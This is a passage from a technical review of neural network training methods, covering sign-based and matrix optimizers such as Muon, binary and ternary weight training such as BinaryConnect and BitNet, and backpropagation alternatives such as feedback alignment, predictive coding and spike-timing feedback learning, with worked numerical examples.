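Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the idea of keeping only the sign from single numbers to whole weight matrices. A number x is its size |x| times its sign. The singular value decomposition factors a matrix M in a similar way, as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains a non-negative strength for each pair of directions. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M, sets every strength to one, and updates the weights with UVᵀ, which for a matrix with a single entry is the sign of that entry.

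For larger matrices, a sign update and Muon's update can differ a lot. If the gradient matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), a sign update replaces every entry with 1, because all four are positive. Muon instead sets the matrix's singular values, 4 and 2, to one, which gives rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Muon's update depends on the relative sizes of the entries, so its success isn't evidence that those sizes are unnecessary.

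Muon does work at scale. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion weights at NVIDIA. Muon and SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, consistently beat AdamW, and they kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. For smaller models, *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) reports final Muon losses of 3.198 on GPT-2-small (about 124 million weights), 3.026 on GPT-2-medium (about 350 million) and 2.786 on a model with 600 million. The paper's own variant improved on these by less than 0.01. Orvieto and Gower point out that large Muon runs still tend to use Adam for some weights, including those that represent individual words.

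Damping also helps matrix-based optimizers. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) argues that the older optimizer Shampoo relates to Muon as Adam does to Signum, and reports that Shampoo's extra adaptation improved token efficiency.

### The backward pass remains

All these methods take the sign, or its matrix counterpart, after a complete backward pass, and the magnitudes matter during that pass. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two outputs through weights of 1. If the output errors are +3 and −1, the error passed back to the hidden unit is 3 − 1 = 2. If they are +1 and −3, it is −2. The output errors have the same signs in both cases, but the hidden unit needs opposite corrections. Replacing the output errors with +1 and −1 before passing them back would give 0 both times.

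The evidence therefore supports discarding most of a gradient's magnitude after computing it. It doesn't show that training still works when the backward pass discards the magnitudes of the errors, or that one bit per weight is enough. Sending errors back through only the signs of the forward weights is a separate approximation that needs its own tests.

The savings are similarly limited, because one-bit gradients reduce the data sent between copies of a network but not the arithmetic, storage or waiting that the backward pass involves within each copy.

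## Training with binary and ternary weights

Even when training uses only the sign of each gradient, the weights remain full-precision numbers. They can also be rounded to two values (+1 and −1) or three (with 0 added). A rounded network takes up much less memory and needs fewer multiplications, because multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a number's sign. But training adjusts weights in small steps, and a weight with only two possible values can't change by a small amount.

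### BinaryConnect

Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015), in *BinaryConnect*, got around this by storing a real number for each weight, now usually called the latent weight, and computing with its sign. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Set the binary weight to +1 if the latent weight is zero or more, and to −1 otherwise.
2. Run the forward pass with the binary weights.
3. Run the backward pass, also with the binary weights, and compute a gradient for each of them.
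4. Apply that gradient to the latent weight.
5. Clip the latent weight to the range from −1 to 1.

In the earlier two-weight network, suppose the input is 1, the target is 0.5, and the latent weights are 0.03 and 0.60. Both binary weights are +1, so the output is 1 and the output error is 0.5. Both gradients are also 0.5, because every factor that multiplies the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each latent weight changes by −0.05. The first goes from 0.03 to −0.02, which flips its binary weight to −1. The second goes from 0.60 to 0.55, and its binary weight stays at +1.

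The second update still counts, because twelve more like it would flip that weight too. The latent weight acts as an accumulator, adding up changes that are individually too small to flip the binary weight. Without it, the program would have to turn an update of −0.05 into either no change or a jump of 2. Courbariaux and colleagues considered precise weights during the update "necessary for SGD to work at all". Clipping keeps latent weights from growing so large that they take too long to change sign. A latent weight of 40 would need about 800 updates of this size to change sign, but a weight of 1 needs only 21.

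On small image benchmarks, the binary networks did slightly better than ordinary ones. Test error was 9.90% against 10.64% on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and 1.29% against 1.30% on MNIST (handwritten digits). Courbariaux and colleagues attributed this to the rounding, which acts as noise and makes it harder for a network to memorise its training data. The ordinary networks were trained without such noise, and when it was added through dropout, a standard method, their error on MNIST fell to 1.01%. A second version of BinaryConnect, which picks each binary weight at random, had an error of 8.27% on CIFAR-10, but those networks used their real-valued weights at test time, so the result isn't evidence that one bit per weight is enough.

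BinaryConnect removes the multiplications from two of the three matrix products in a training step. The third product, which computes the weight gradients, still needs them because neither the errors nor the activations it combines are binary.

### The straight-through estimator

Step 4 uses an approximation called the straight-through estimator. The backward pass computes a gradient for the binary weight, but the program applies it to the latent weight as if the slope of the rounding step were one. The true slope is zero everywhere except at the jump from −1 to +1, so multiplying by it, as the chain rule requires, would leave every weight unchanged.

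This makes the gradient biased, meaning wrong on average and not just noisy. In the example, a gradient of 0.5 implied that slightly lowering the first weight would reduce the loss. But the binary weight jumped to −1, so the output became −1 and the loss rose from 0.125 to 1.125. On the next step, the output error was −1.5, the first latent weight rose to 0.13, and the binary weight flipped back.

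The size of the bias is easiest to calculate for the random version of BinaryConnect, in which a latent weight w becomes +1 with probability (w + 1)/2. Suppose the first latent weight is 0.6 and the second binary weight stays at +1. The first binary weight is then +1 with probability 0.8. Raising w makes +1 more likely, and the expected loss changes at a rate of

½ × (0.125 − 1.125) = −0.5

so w should rise. The average straight-through gradient, however, is

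0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = +0.1

so w falls. It would settle at 0.5, where the average output equals the target, even though a constant +1 gives a lower expected loss.

The bias comes from the curvature of the loss between −1 and +1. It probably does less harm in a large network, where a unit sums thousands of inputs and one flip hardly changes the total. But some weights do get stuck. Courbariaux and colleagues found latent weights in the first layer that stayed near zero, apparently without settling on either value.

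### Early binarized networks

BinaryNet restricted activations as well as weights to ±1. Each product is then +1 when the weight and activation agree and −1 when they don't, so a chip can compute a weighted sum by counting agreements. With 64 inputs and 40 agreements, the sum is 40 − 24 = 16. XNOR-Net, named after the logic operation that tests for agreement, added real-valued scaling factors to recover some of the magnitude lost in binarization. For example, weights of 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6 can become 0.6 times +1, −1 and +1.

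These networks lost a lot of accuracy on harder tasks. *BOLD* (Nguyen, Ocampo and colleagues, 2024) lists 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a full-precision network and about 90% for BinaryConnect, BinaryNet and XNOR-Net. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network reached 69.7% at full precision, 51.2% as an XNOR-Net and 42.2% as a BinaryNet. Later designs recovered most of the difference with extra full-precision parts and more elaborate training. One, BNext, reached 68.4% by learning partly from a full-precision network.

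### Ternary language models

Most current work on very low precision concerns language models, and its best-known product is Microsoft's BitNet. Recent versions use ternary weights, in which a zero removes an input's effect on a unit. The program divides the latent weights by their average magnitude and rounds each result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. For example, latent weights of 0.9, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.7 have an average magnitude of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.8, −0.6, 0.2 and −1.4, so the ternary weights are 1, −1, 0 and −1.

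Three equally likely values take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which is why this version is called BitNet b1.58. Weights in real models can take fewer bits. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 ternary models and found that up to 51.5% of the weights were zero. Using one bit to mark whether each weight is zero, and a sign bit only for nonzero weights, takes an average of 1.485 bits per weight in the sparsest model.

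*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) reported that a ternary model with three billion weights had a perplexity of 9.91, slightly better than the 10.04 of a full-precision model of the same size. The ternary model used 2.22 gigabytes of memory instead of 7.89.

In *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) then trained a ternary model with two billion weights from scratch on four trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was 54.2. The best full-precision model in the comparison, Qwen2.5 1.5B, scored 55.2, and MiniCPM 2B, which is closer in size, scored 42.1. BitNet scored lower than Qwen on general knowledge (53.2 against 60.3 on the MMLU test) and slightly higher on school mathematics. It used an estimated 0.028 joules when generating text, compared with 0.347 for Qwen and 0.649 for MiniCPM. The models had very different training data, so these scores can't isolate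 the effect of precision.

A more demanding comparison is with a full-precision model rounded to four bits after training. Rounding Qwen2.5 1.5B this way shrank it to 0.7 gigabytes but lowered its average on three benchmarks from 55.7 to about 52. BitNet averaged 55.0 on the same benchmarks and needed 0.4 gigabytes.

Newer ternary models start from an existing full-precision model. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* describes one with 27 billion weights, which the company released in September 2026. In *Ternix*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller one to imitate its full-precision original. The scores below come from different benchmark sets, so they are comparable only within a row.

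| Ternary model | Full-precision model | Memory for weights (GB) | Energy (J, estimated) | Ternary score as share of full-precision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.4 vs 2.6 (without embeddings) | 0.028 vs 0.347 | 98.1% |
| Ternix-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 2.53 vs 19.31 | – | 76.9% |
| Bonsai 2 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | 5.9 vs about 54 | – | 98.2% |

Bonsai shows that a large model can lose very little from ternary weights, but Ternix lost more. Ternix was trained on only about 0.66 billion tokens, which may explain part of its loss. A four-bit version of the original model kept 99% of the score in 6.17 gigabytes, so nearly all of the loss came from going below four bits. *pQuant* (2026) found that adding more one-bit weights was not enough to make such models scale well.

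These savings apply to running a model, not to training it. Ma and colleagues released a separate set of 16-bit master weights for training only, and Xu and colleagues trained Ternix with the straight-through estimator and 32-bit optimizer states. Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, counts 97 bits of training state per binary weight: 32 for the latent weight, 64 for Adam's two running averages and one for the sign. A binary model with 100 million weights needs 12.5 megabytes to store but about 1.2 gigabytes to train.

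### Shrinking the accumulator

In *Latent Weights Do Not Exist*, Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) argued that latent weights are not really weights. The size of a latent weight affects only how large a change is needed to flip its sign, not the network's output, so its main role is to provide inertia. Their optimizer, Bop, replaces the latent weight with a running average of gradients and flips the binary weight when that average crosses a threshold. Storing the average still takes about 32 bits per weight.

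Bonin reduced the total training state to three to nine bits per weight. His method is closely related to error feedback, the correction used with one-bit gradients. A small buffer collects the part of each update that the binary weight can't represent. When the buffer passes a threshold, the weight flips and the program subtracts the size of the flip from the buffer.

The buffer has so few levels that ordinary rounding would erase every update. If the levels are 0.1 apart, for example, an update of 0.001 rounds to zero. Bonin therefore rounds at random, so that this update moves the buffer by a whole level one time in a hundred and the average change is correct.

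With 19 million binary weights, an eight-bit buffer gave a loss 2.9% higher than latent weights did on one text collection and 1.0% higher on another. With a four-bit buffer, the loss was about 22% and 6% higher. Bonin found that a small integer latent weight with random rounding works as well as the buffer. So his method shrinks the accumulator without removing it, and it still relies on straight-through gradients from a backward pass.

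### Training with Boolean logic

Nguyen and colleagues went further and replaced the real-valued gradient with a Boolean rule. For each Boolean weight, the program checks whether changing the weight from false to true raises or lowers the loss on each example, then adds up the results over the batch. If the loss rises for 60 examples and falls for 40, the signal is +20, and a true weight should become false. In practice, the optimizer accumulates these signals over many steps, flips the weight when the total favors a change, and then resets the total to zero.

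Each layer gets a signal from the layer above, combines it with its own weights and passes the result down, which is the chain rule of backpropagation in Boolean form. *Highly Efficient and Effective LLMs with Multi-Boolean Architectures* (2025) extends the approach to large language models, and its derivation also starts from a signal sent down by the layer above.

On ImageNet, the Boolean version of the 18-layer network reached 51.8%, compared with 69.7% at full precision. It reached 66.9% with four times as many filters, and 70.0% when it also learned from a larger full-precision network. The estimated energy for a training step was then about a quarter of the full-precision figure on an Nvidia V100, but no Boolean training chip exists on which to check the estimate. The first and last layers remained at full precision. On a set of language-understanding tasks, a Boolean version of the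 language model BERT averaged 70.9, compared with 83.9 for the original.

### Binary errors and local rules

One-bit gradients left open whether the backward pass itself could discard the magnitudes of errors. Colombo, Pittorino and colleagues (2025), in *BEP*, tested this by sending down a list of desired activations, each +1 or −1:

a*ₗ = sign(Wₗ₊₁ᵀ (gₗ₊₁ ⊙ a*ₗ₊₁))

Here a* is the desired activation, and g is 1 for units close to switching and 0 for the rest. The formula has the same form as backpropagation's error rule, including the transposed weights. Each connection adds up the resulting corrections in a 16-bit integer, and its binary weight is the sign of that integer.

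BEP worked on small networks. Across 30 time-series tasks, it was on average 10.6 points more accurate than straight-through training on recurrent networks that were equally binary. Straight-through networks that could also rescale their activations with full-precision numbers did better than BEP on 17 of the 30 tasks.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers does remove the path between layers. Colombo, Pittorino and Roveri (2024), in *Training multi-layer binary neural networks with random local binary error signals*, gave each layer a fixed random classifier that turns its activations into a guess at the label. If the guess is wrong or too uncertain, the program divides the layer's units into groups and corrects only the easiest unit to fix in each group, by raising or lowering eight-bit integers behind the binary weights. The rule is local given the label, and the layers can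 train independently.

With the smallest memory budget, the local rule beat full-precision training by up to 35 points. However, the budget included the training data, so the full-precision network had fewer training examples. Two of the four datasets consisted of features from AlexNet, an image network already trained with backpropagation. BEP was up to 6.9 points more accurate than the local rule in the smallest networks, but the difference shrank as the networks grew, and the local rule was slightly more accurate in one of the larger ones. On tasks this small, a global error seems to help most when the network has few units.

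In *Local Learning Rules For Deep Neural Networks with Two-State Neurons* (Høier, 2025), "two-state" refers to the two internal values each neuron holds, which need not be binary, rather than to binary weights. The average of the two values is the neuron's prediction, and their difference is its error. A neuron with values of 0.7 and 0.5 has a prediction of 0.6 and an error of magnitude 0.2. Both values are present at once, so a connection can update from the states of the two neurons it joins, without separate forward and backward phases or the slope of the activation function.

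Høier's experiments go up to VGG16, a 16-layer image network much deeper than those in the binary local experiments. But errors still travel down through the transposed weights while activity travels up, so weight transport remains. The thesis includes a method for binary weights, AdaSTE, but it is a variant of backpropagation with a modified straight-through estimator.

### Precision and the backward path

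A network can compute with binary or ternary weights, but training it requires storing small weight changes with enough precision for them to add up. In Bonin's experiments, eight bits were nearly enough for this and four were not, though his networks were about a hundred times smaller than the 2025 BitNet model.

Neither kind of precision affects whether a layer can compute its own error. In the two-weight network, the correct direction for changing the first weight still depends on the sign of the second, even when the second weight stores only its sign. Rounding reduces the number of bits in the error signal from later layers, but the first layer still can't update until that signal arrives. The rule with random classifiers avoids this delay by giving each layer its own error, which a full-precision network could do just as well.

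## Carrying errors back without copying the weights

When backpropagation computes the error at a hidden layer, it multiplies the error from the layer above by the transpose of the forward weights:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₗ)

This need for a transposed copy is called weight transport. It is easy on a conventional computer, but a synapse in the brain carries signals in only one direction, so errors would have to travel back through separate connections that match the forward ones.

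Analog chips that imitate neurons have the same problem, and copying the stored weights wouldn't fully solve it, because the weights' effects have to match too. *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that components on such a chip always differ slightly, so the same stored weight can have a stronger effect in one place than in another.

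### Three substitutes for the transposed weights

Feedback alignment replaces the transposed weights with a fixed random matrix B. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues introduced it in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016). Errors still travel down one layer at a time:

δₗ = (Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₗ)

Sign-symmetry keeps the signs of the forward weights on the way back and drops their sizes:

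δₗ = (sign(Wₗ₊₁)ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₗ)

Sign-symmetry still copies one bit per weight, so it reduces weight transport without removing it. If every forward weight is already +1 or −1, sign-symmetry is identical to backpropagation. Sign-only weight updates are a different approximation, because they round the gradient after an exact backward pass.

Direct feedback alignment, which Nøkland proposed in *Direct feedback alignment provides learning in deep neural networks* (2016), skips the layers in between. Each hidden layer receives the output error δ_L through a random matrix of its own:

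δₗ = (Bₗ δ_L) ⊙ σ′(zₗ)

The two-weight network has an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 2, and a target of 2, so its output error is −1. Backpropagation sends −2 to the hidden layer, sign-symmetry sends −1, and feedback alignment with a random weight of 0.5 sends −0.5. Direct feedback alignment with the same random weight also sends −0.5, since there is only one layer to cross. All four signals raise the first weight, which moves the output toward the target.

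If the second weight is instead −2, the output error becomes −3. Backpropagation sends back 6 and sign-symmetry sends back 3, so both lower the first weight. The random weight is still positive, at 0.5, so it sends back −1.5 and raises the first weight instead of lowering it.

Sign-symmetry can fail too when a unit feeds several others. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two outputs through weights of 3 and −0.1, and the output errors are 1 and 2. The correct hidden error is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, but using only the signs of the weights gives 1 − 2 = −1.

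### Why random feedback can work

An update doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly to lower the loss. Treat the gradient g and its substitute u as arrows with one coordinate per weight. A small enough step along −u lowers the loss whenever the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently whenever its cosine is positive:

cos θ = (g · u) / (|g| |u|) > 0

The true gradient in the example is (−2, −0.5). With a random feedback weight of 0.5, the substitute gradient is (−0.5, −0.5), which is 31 degrees from the true gradient. With a feedback weight of −1, it is (1, −0.5), which is 139 degrees from the true gradient, and the loss rises.

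A random feedback weight is as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one, so in this network about half of all choices start badly. Feedback alignment can still recover, because the forward weights change until they agree with the feedback. Write b for the feedback weight, e for the output error, and w₁ and w₂ for the two forward weights. With an input of 1, the updates are

Δw₁ = −η b e

Δw₂ = −η e w₁

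Multiplying the first line by w₁ and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, so w₁Δw₁ = bΔw₂. For very small steps, w₁Δw₁ is the change in ½w₁², and therefore

b w₂ − ½w₁² = constant

As w₁ moves away from zero in either direction, b w₂ must increase, which pushes w₂ towards the sign of b. Once the signs agree, the feedback changes w₁ in the right direction.

With b = −1, the bad choice, the first weight falls from 0.5 through zero, and the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 6.8 before it falls. The second weight shrinks and eventually turns negative too. The network still solves the task, settling at weights of about −2.43 and −0.82, whose product is the target of 2.

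Something similar happens in larger networks. Feedback through B leaves B's pattern in the lower layer's weights, and so in its activations. The upper layer's update multiplies errors by those activations, so its weights gradually acquire a component that resembles Bᵀ. In *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, Robertson and Koyejo (2023) also explain alignment through a conservation law linking weight changes to an implicit regularization that maintains alignment with the gradient.

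Feedback alignment is not guaranteed to succeed in a nonlinear network. Gierlich and colleagues trained a chain of two model neurons to imitate another chain with fixed weights. In about half of the runs, the random feedback started with the wrong sign, and feedback alignment then moved the forward weights away from their targets.

Direct feedback alignment often fails on convolutional networks, the usual design for images. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, which leaves it little freedom to adjust them to match an arbitrary random matrix.

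### From ImageNet failures to partial success

Random feedback first succeeded on small tasks. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested feedback alignment and target propagation on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. Their networks processed small patches of each image, as convolutional networks do, but used separate weights at each position because neurons have no known way to share weights. Test error was 71.4% with backpropagation, 93.1% with feedback alignment and 98.3% with the best form of target propagation, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

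The backpropagation result is also poor, and even an ordinary convolutional network in the same comparison had an error of 63.9%. But the difference between methods is large, though it was much smaller on handwritten digits. Bartunov and colleagues warned that it was too early to conclude that target propagation can't do better, because years of work had gone into designs that suit backpropagation.

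One attempt to run direct feedback alignment on ImageNet failed because the feedback matrices did not fit in 16 gigabytes of memory. The first layer of the network had about 150,000 activations, so connecting each of them to 1,000 outputs would take 150 million feedback weights for that layer alone.

Sign-symmetry did much better. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used it to train standard image networks on ImageNet, including one with 18 layers, and came close to backpropagation's accuracy. Gierlich and colleagues, reviewing this and other work, conclude that correct signs are the most important condition for good performance. Bartunov and colleagues used different networks, so the comparison with their results is imperfect, but it suggests that the exact sizes of the feedback weights matter much less than their signs.

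Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) tested direct feedback alignment beyond image classification in *Direct feedback alignment scales to modern deep learning tasks and architectures*. The method came close to backpropagation on several tasks, including recommendation and the synthesis of new views of a scene, but fell further behind on transformers, the networks behind language models. Caillon and colleagues report perplexity, where lower is better, for the same language-modelling protocol on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Backpropagation reached 29.8. Direct feedback alignment reached 52.0 when each transformer block received one error signal and used ordinary backpropagation inside the block, and 93.3 when each part of a block received its own signal.

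In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) examined whether direct feedback alignment could save enough computation to make up for its higher loss. They measured how the loss of transformer language models fell as training computation increased. For any given amount of computation, they found that backpropagation gave a lower loss, even allowing for the possible savings from direct feedback alignment.

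### Learning the feedback

The next step was to stop using fixed random matrices. Caillon and colleagues' method, GrAPE, adjusts each feedback matrix during training. Let J be the matrix of slopes that tells how each network output would respond to each activation in a layer. GrAPE adds a random perturbation p to the layer and computes the resulting change in the output, Jp, as part of the forward pass. It then estimates the whole matrix as

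Ĵ = (Jp) pᵀ

which is correct on average, and turns the feedback matrix towards this estimate.

The "guarantee" in the paper's title is that the expected cosine between Ĵ and J is positive. For a layer with n units, it is at least

√(2/(πn)) · ‖J‖₂ / ‖J‖_F

where the last fraction, a ratio of two measures of the matrix's size, never exceeds 1. With 1,024 units the lower bound is therefore 0.025 at best, which corresponds to an angle of 88.6 degrees. That is barely on the right side of 90, and it concerns the estimate rather than the weight update that the network finally makes.

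Caillon and colleagues also found that deep networks still need occasional backpropagation. They ran an ordinary backward pass on one batch per epoch (one pass through the training data), which is about one batch in 195 on CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the last row, which gives perplexity.

| Network and dataset | Backprop | Direct feedback alignment | The same, with one backprop step per epoch | GrAPE | GrAPE with one backprop step per epoch |
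|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70.3 | 1.0 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 71.4 | 24.3 | 62.4 | 29.3 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet | 56.9 | 15.3 | 48.4 | 20.2 | 51.7 |
| Transformer, WikiText-103 | 29.8 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 42.3 | 33.1 |

On the 56-layer ResNet, most of the improvement comes from the backpropagation steps, which improve plain direct feedback alignment by 38 points on CIFAR-100. Learning the feedback improves it by only five. On the transformer, the two changes help about equally. The results are therefore encouraging for running the backward pass rarely, but they are weaker evidence that a network can do without it.

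In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single feedback matrix, even a learned one, can be correct for every example, because the correct feedback depends on the slopes of all the layers above, which change with each example. They attach a small two-layer network to each hidden layer and train it to predict the label from that layer's activations. They then use the small network's slopes at the current activations as the feedback matrix. Unlike a predicted gradient, this matrix still has to be multiplied by the real output error.

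On ImageNet, their method reached 61.3% accuracy with a 32-layer ResNet, compared with 44.2% for direct feedback alignment and 69.2% for backpropagation. With a small vision transformer, it reached 66.3%, compared with 0.7% for direct feedback alignment and 73.6% for backpropagation. These are the best ImageNet results so far for this family, but each network was divided into only three modules, with ordinary backpropagation inside each one. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 55.4% with four modules to 50.5% with sixteen, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation.

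### Letting activity settle first

In another family of rules, the network's activity shifts in response to the target, and the weights change once the activity has settled. These rules use no separate error signal.

In predictive coding, each layer compares its activity with a prediction. In the version that researchers mostly use for classification, the predictions run upwards, so the error at layer l is the difference between its activity and what the layer below would normally produce:

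εₗ = aₗ − f(aₗ₋₁)

After a forward pass all these errors are zero. The program then holds the output at the target, which creates an error at the top, and lets the hidden activities move so as to reduce the sum of squared errors. For layers without a nonlinear function, each settling step is

aₗ ← aₗ + α(−εₗ + Wₗ₊₁ᵀ εₗ₊₁)

with α as the step size. Once the activities stop moving, the weights change by

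ΔWₗ = η εₗ aₗ₋₁ᵀ

In the two-weight network, holding the output at 2 moves the hidden activity from 0.5 to 0.9. The remaining errors are 0.4 at the hidden layer and 0.2 at the output. The weight changes are proportional to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first weight and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the second. Backpropagation would change both weights in the same direction, but in proportion to 2 and 0.5.

Predictive coding gives the same weight changes as backpropagation only under extra conditions, such as freezing every prediction and every slope at its value from the forward pass. The output error in the example then stays at 1, the hidden error settles at 2 × 1 = 2, and the weight changes are 2 and 0.5, as in backpropagation. But the network then has to store its old predictions while its activities change, and the repeated settling steps take a lot of computation. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020)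 reported in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* that their predictive coding network needed roughly a hundred times as much computation as backpropagation.

The other condition is to push the output only slightly towards the target, which is the idea behind equilibrium propagation. Scellier and Bengio proposed it in 2017 for any system that settles into a state of low energy, such as a network of electrical components. The system settles once on its own. Then a weak nudge of strength β pulls the output towards the target, and the system settles again. If F is the total energy including the nudge, the gradient for a weight W is approximately

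(1/β) × (∂F/∂W when nudged − ∂F/∂W when free)

and this becomes exact as β approaches zero. With β = 0.01, a predictive coding version of the two-weight network gives weight changes of 1.90 and 0.49. Comparing two opposite nudges, one towards the target and one away from it, cancels most of the remaining error and gives 2.005 and 0.499.

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) used opposite nudges to train a 10-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet images. The network's top-5 error, the share of images whose correct category was not among its five best guesses, was 13.2%, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Holding the output at the target worked about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100, but clearly worse on a version of ImageNet with small images.

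The deepest predictive coding networks have up to 128 layers. Kerjan and colleagues credit them to Innocenti and colleagues, who kept the activities stable at that depth by rescaling terms in the energy. These networks learned only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, so predictive coding has not yet trained networks this deep on harder tasks. Settling is also getting faster. Goemaere and colleagues (2025) sped up their simulations more than a hundredfold by adjusting the errors directly instead of the activities.

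None of this removes weight transport. Predictive coding's settling step contains Wₗ₊₁ᵀ, just as backpropagation does, so the ImageNet result doesn't show that a network can learn well with mismatched feedback. Equilibrium propagation also normally assumes symmetric connections. In some physical systems that assumption holds automatically, because an ordinary resistor conducts equally well in both directions. Such a system would also settle without a program simulating each step, but physical demonstrations have so far been very small. Kerjan and colleagues ran their experiment on ordinary graphics processors and say it is unclear whether a device could implement their network efficiently.

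### Target propagation

Target propagation avoids weight transport by training a second set of weights, g, to reconstruct each layer's input from its output. It then sends the desired output down through these approximate inverses to give each layer a desired activation âₗ, and adjusts the layer's weights to bring its activation closer to âₗ.

If the inverses are inexact, this disturbs layers that were already correct. Suppose the second weight of the example is 2, but the learned inverse multiplies by 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the hidden activity is 1, the output is 2 and nothing needs to change, yet the inverse asks for a hidden activity of 0.8. Difference target propagation adds the inverse's own reconstruction error back in:

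âₗ = g(âₗ₊₁) + [aₗ − g(aₗ₊₁)]

The hidden target becomes 0.8 + (1 − 0.8) = 1, and the layer stays where it is.

Classification causes a further problem because the desired output for every picture of a dog is the same short list of numbers, and no inverse can recover the details of a particular picture from it. The original version of difference target propagation avoided this by using an ordinary gradient to set the target for the last hidden layer. When Bartunov and colleagues removed that gradient, ImageNet error rose from 98.3% to 99.3%. On CIFAR-10, adding 512 outputs that carried more information about the picture restored part of the lost accuracy.

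### Feedback that aligns itself

If mismatched feedback is the problem, the feedback weights could learn to match the forward weights. An old method by Kolen and Pollack does this by giving each forward weight and its feedback partner the same change at every step, while both decay slightly towards zero. The equal changes don't affect the difference between the two weights, but the decay shrinks it. With a decay of 1% per step, the difference halves about every 69 steps.

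Gierlich and colleagues object that this transports weight updates instead of weights. Two separate synapses would have to make identical changes, which is unrealistic when every component is noisy. An alternative is to infer the forward weight from its effects. *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019) does this for spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. The method estimates how much a neuron's spikes influence the neurons it feeds, and it improved on feedback alignment on several image datasets. According to Gierlich and colleagues, however, it requires a special stimulation phase.

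The rule that Gierlich and colleagues developed in Bern, and published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, uses only the timing of spikes. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other, and the connection from A to B is the stronger one. B then tends to fire soon after A, while A responds to B more slowly. Each synapse can detect this imbalance, because it receives the spikes of both neurons. The rule weakens a synapse when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron, and strengthens it when the order is reversed. Closer pairs of spikes have a larger effect:

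ΔW = −η exp(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first

ΔW = +η exp(−Δt/τ) if the receiver fires first

Here Δt is the time between the spikes and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. The two changes balance when the connections are equally strong. If only the feedback synapse follows the rule, its weight moves towards the forward weight and then tracks it. Random noise is essential because it spreads out the spike times enough for the imbalance to show.

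On CIFAR-10, a network with this feedback reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for backpropagation, 78.7% for the Kolen–Pollack method and 69.5% for feedback alignment. The network had two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the rule aligned only the fully connected ones. Before each epoch, a separate spiking simulation learned the feedback weights, which a conventional network then used for training. The experiment shows that spike timing can supply good feedback weights, but it has not yet shown that a spiking network can learn the whole task this way. Mihai Petrovici, who led the work, says in the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) that "our goal is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers."

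The MIT research that Michalowski described goes further, because it doesn't assume that forward and feedback neurons come in pairs. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in October 2026) starts with a forward stream and a feedback stream that may have different numbers of neurons. Random connections link the neurons within each stream and across the two. Signals between the streams only guide how neurons' connections change and don't make the neurons fire. All four sets of connections learn by similar rules, each with a small decay. A connection between the streams changes in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. For a connection within a stream, the rule multiplies the sending neuron's activity by the signal that the receiving neuron gets from the other stream.

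The cross-connections in the two directions receive matching changes, so they align for the same reason as in the Kolen–Pollack method. Liao and colleagues proved this alignment for equal learning rates. In stable runs, the whole feedback path usually came to match the forward path, though they did not prove that it would. When the paths match, the weight change is close to the gradient multiplied by a learned matrix that can't reverse the gradient's direction.

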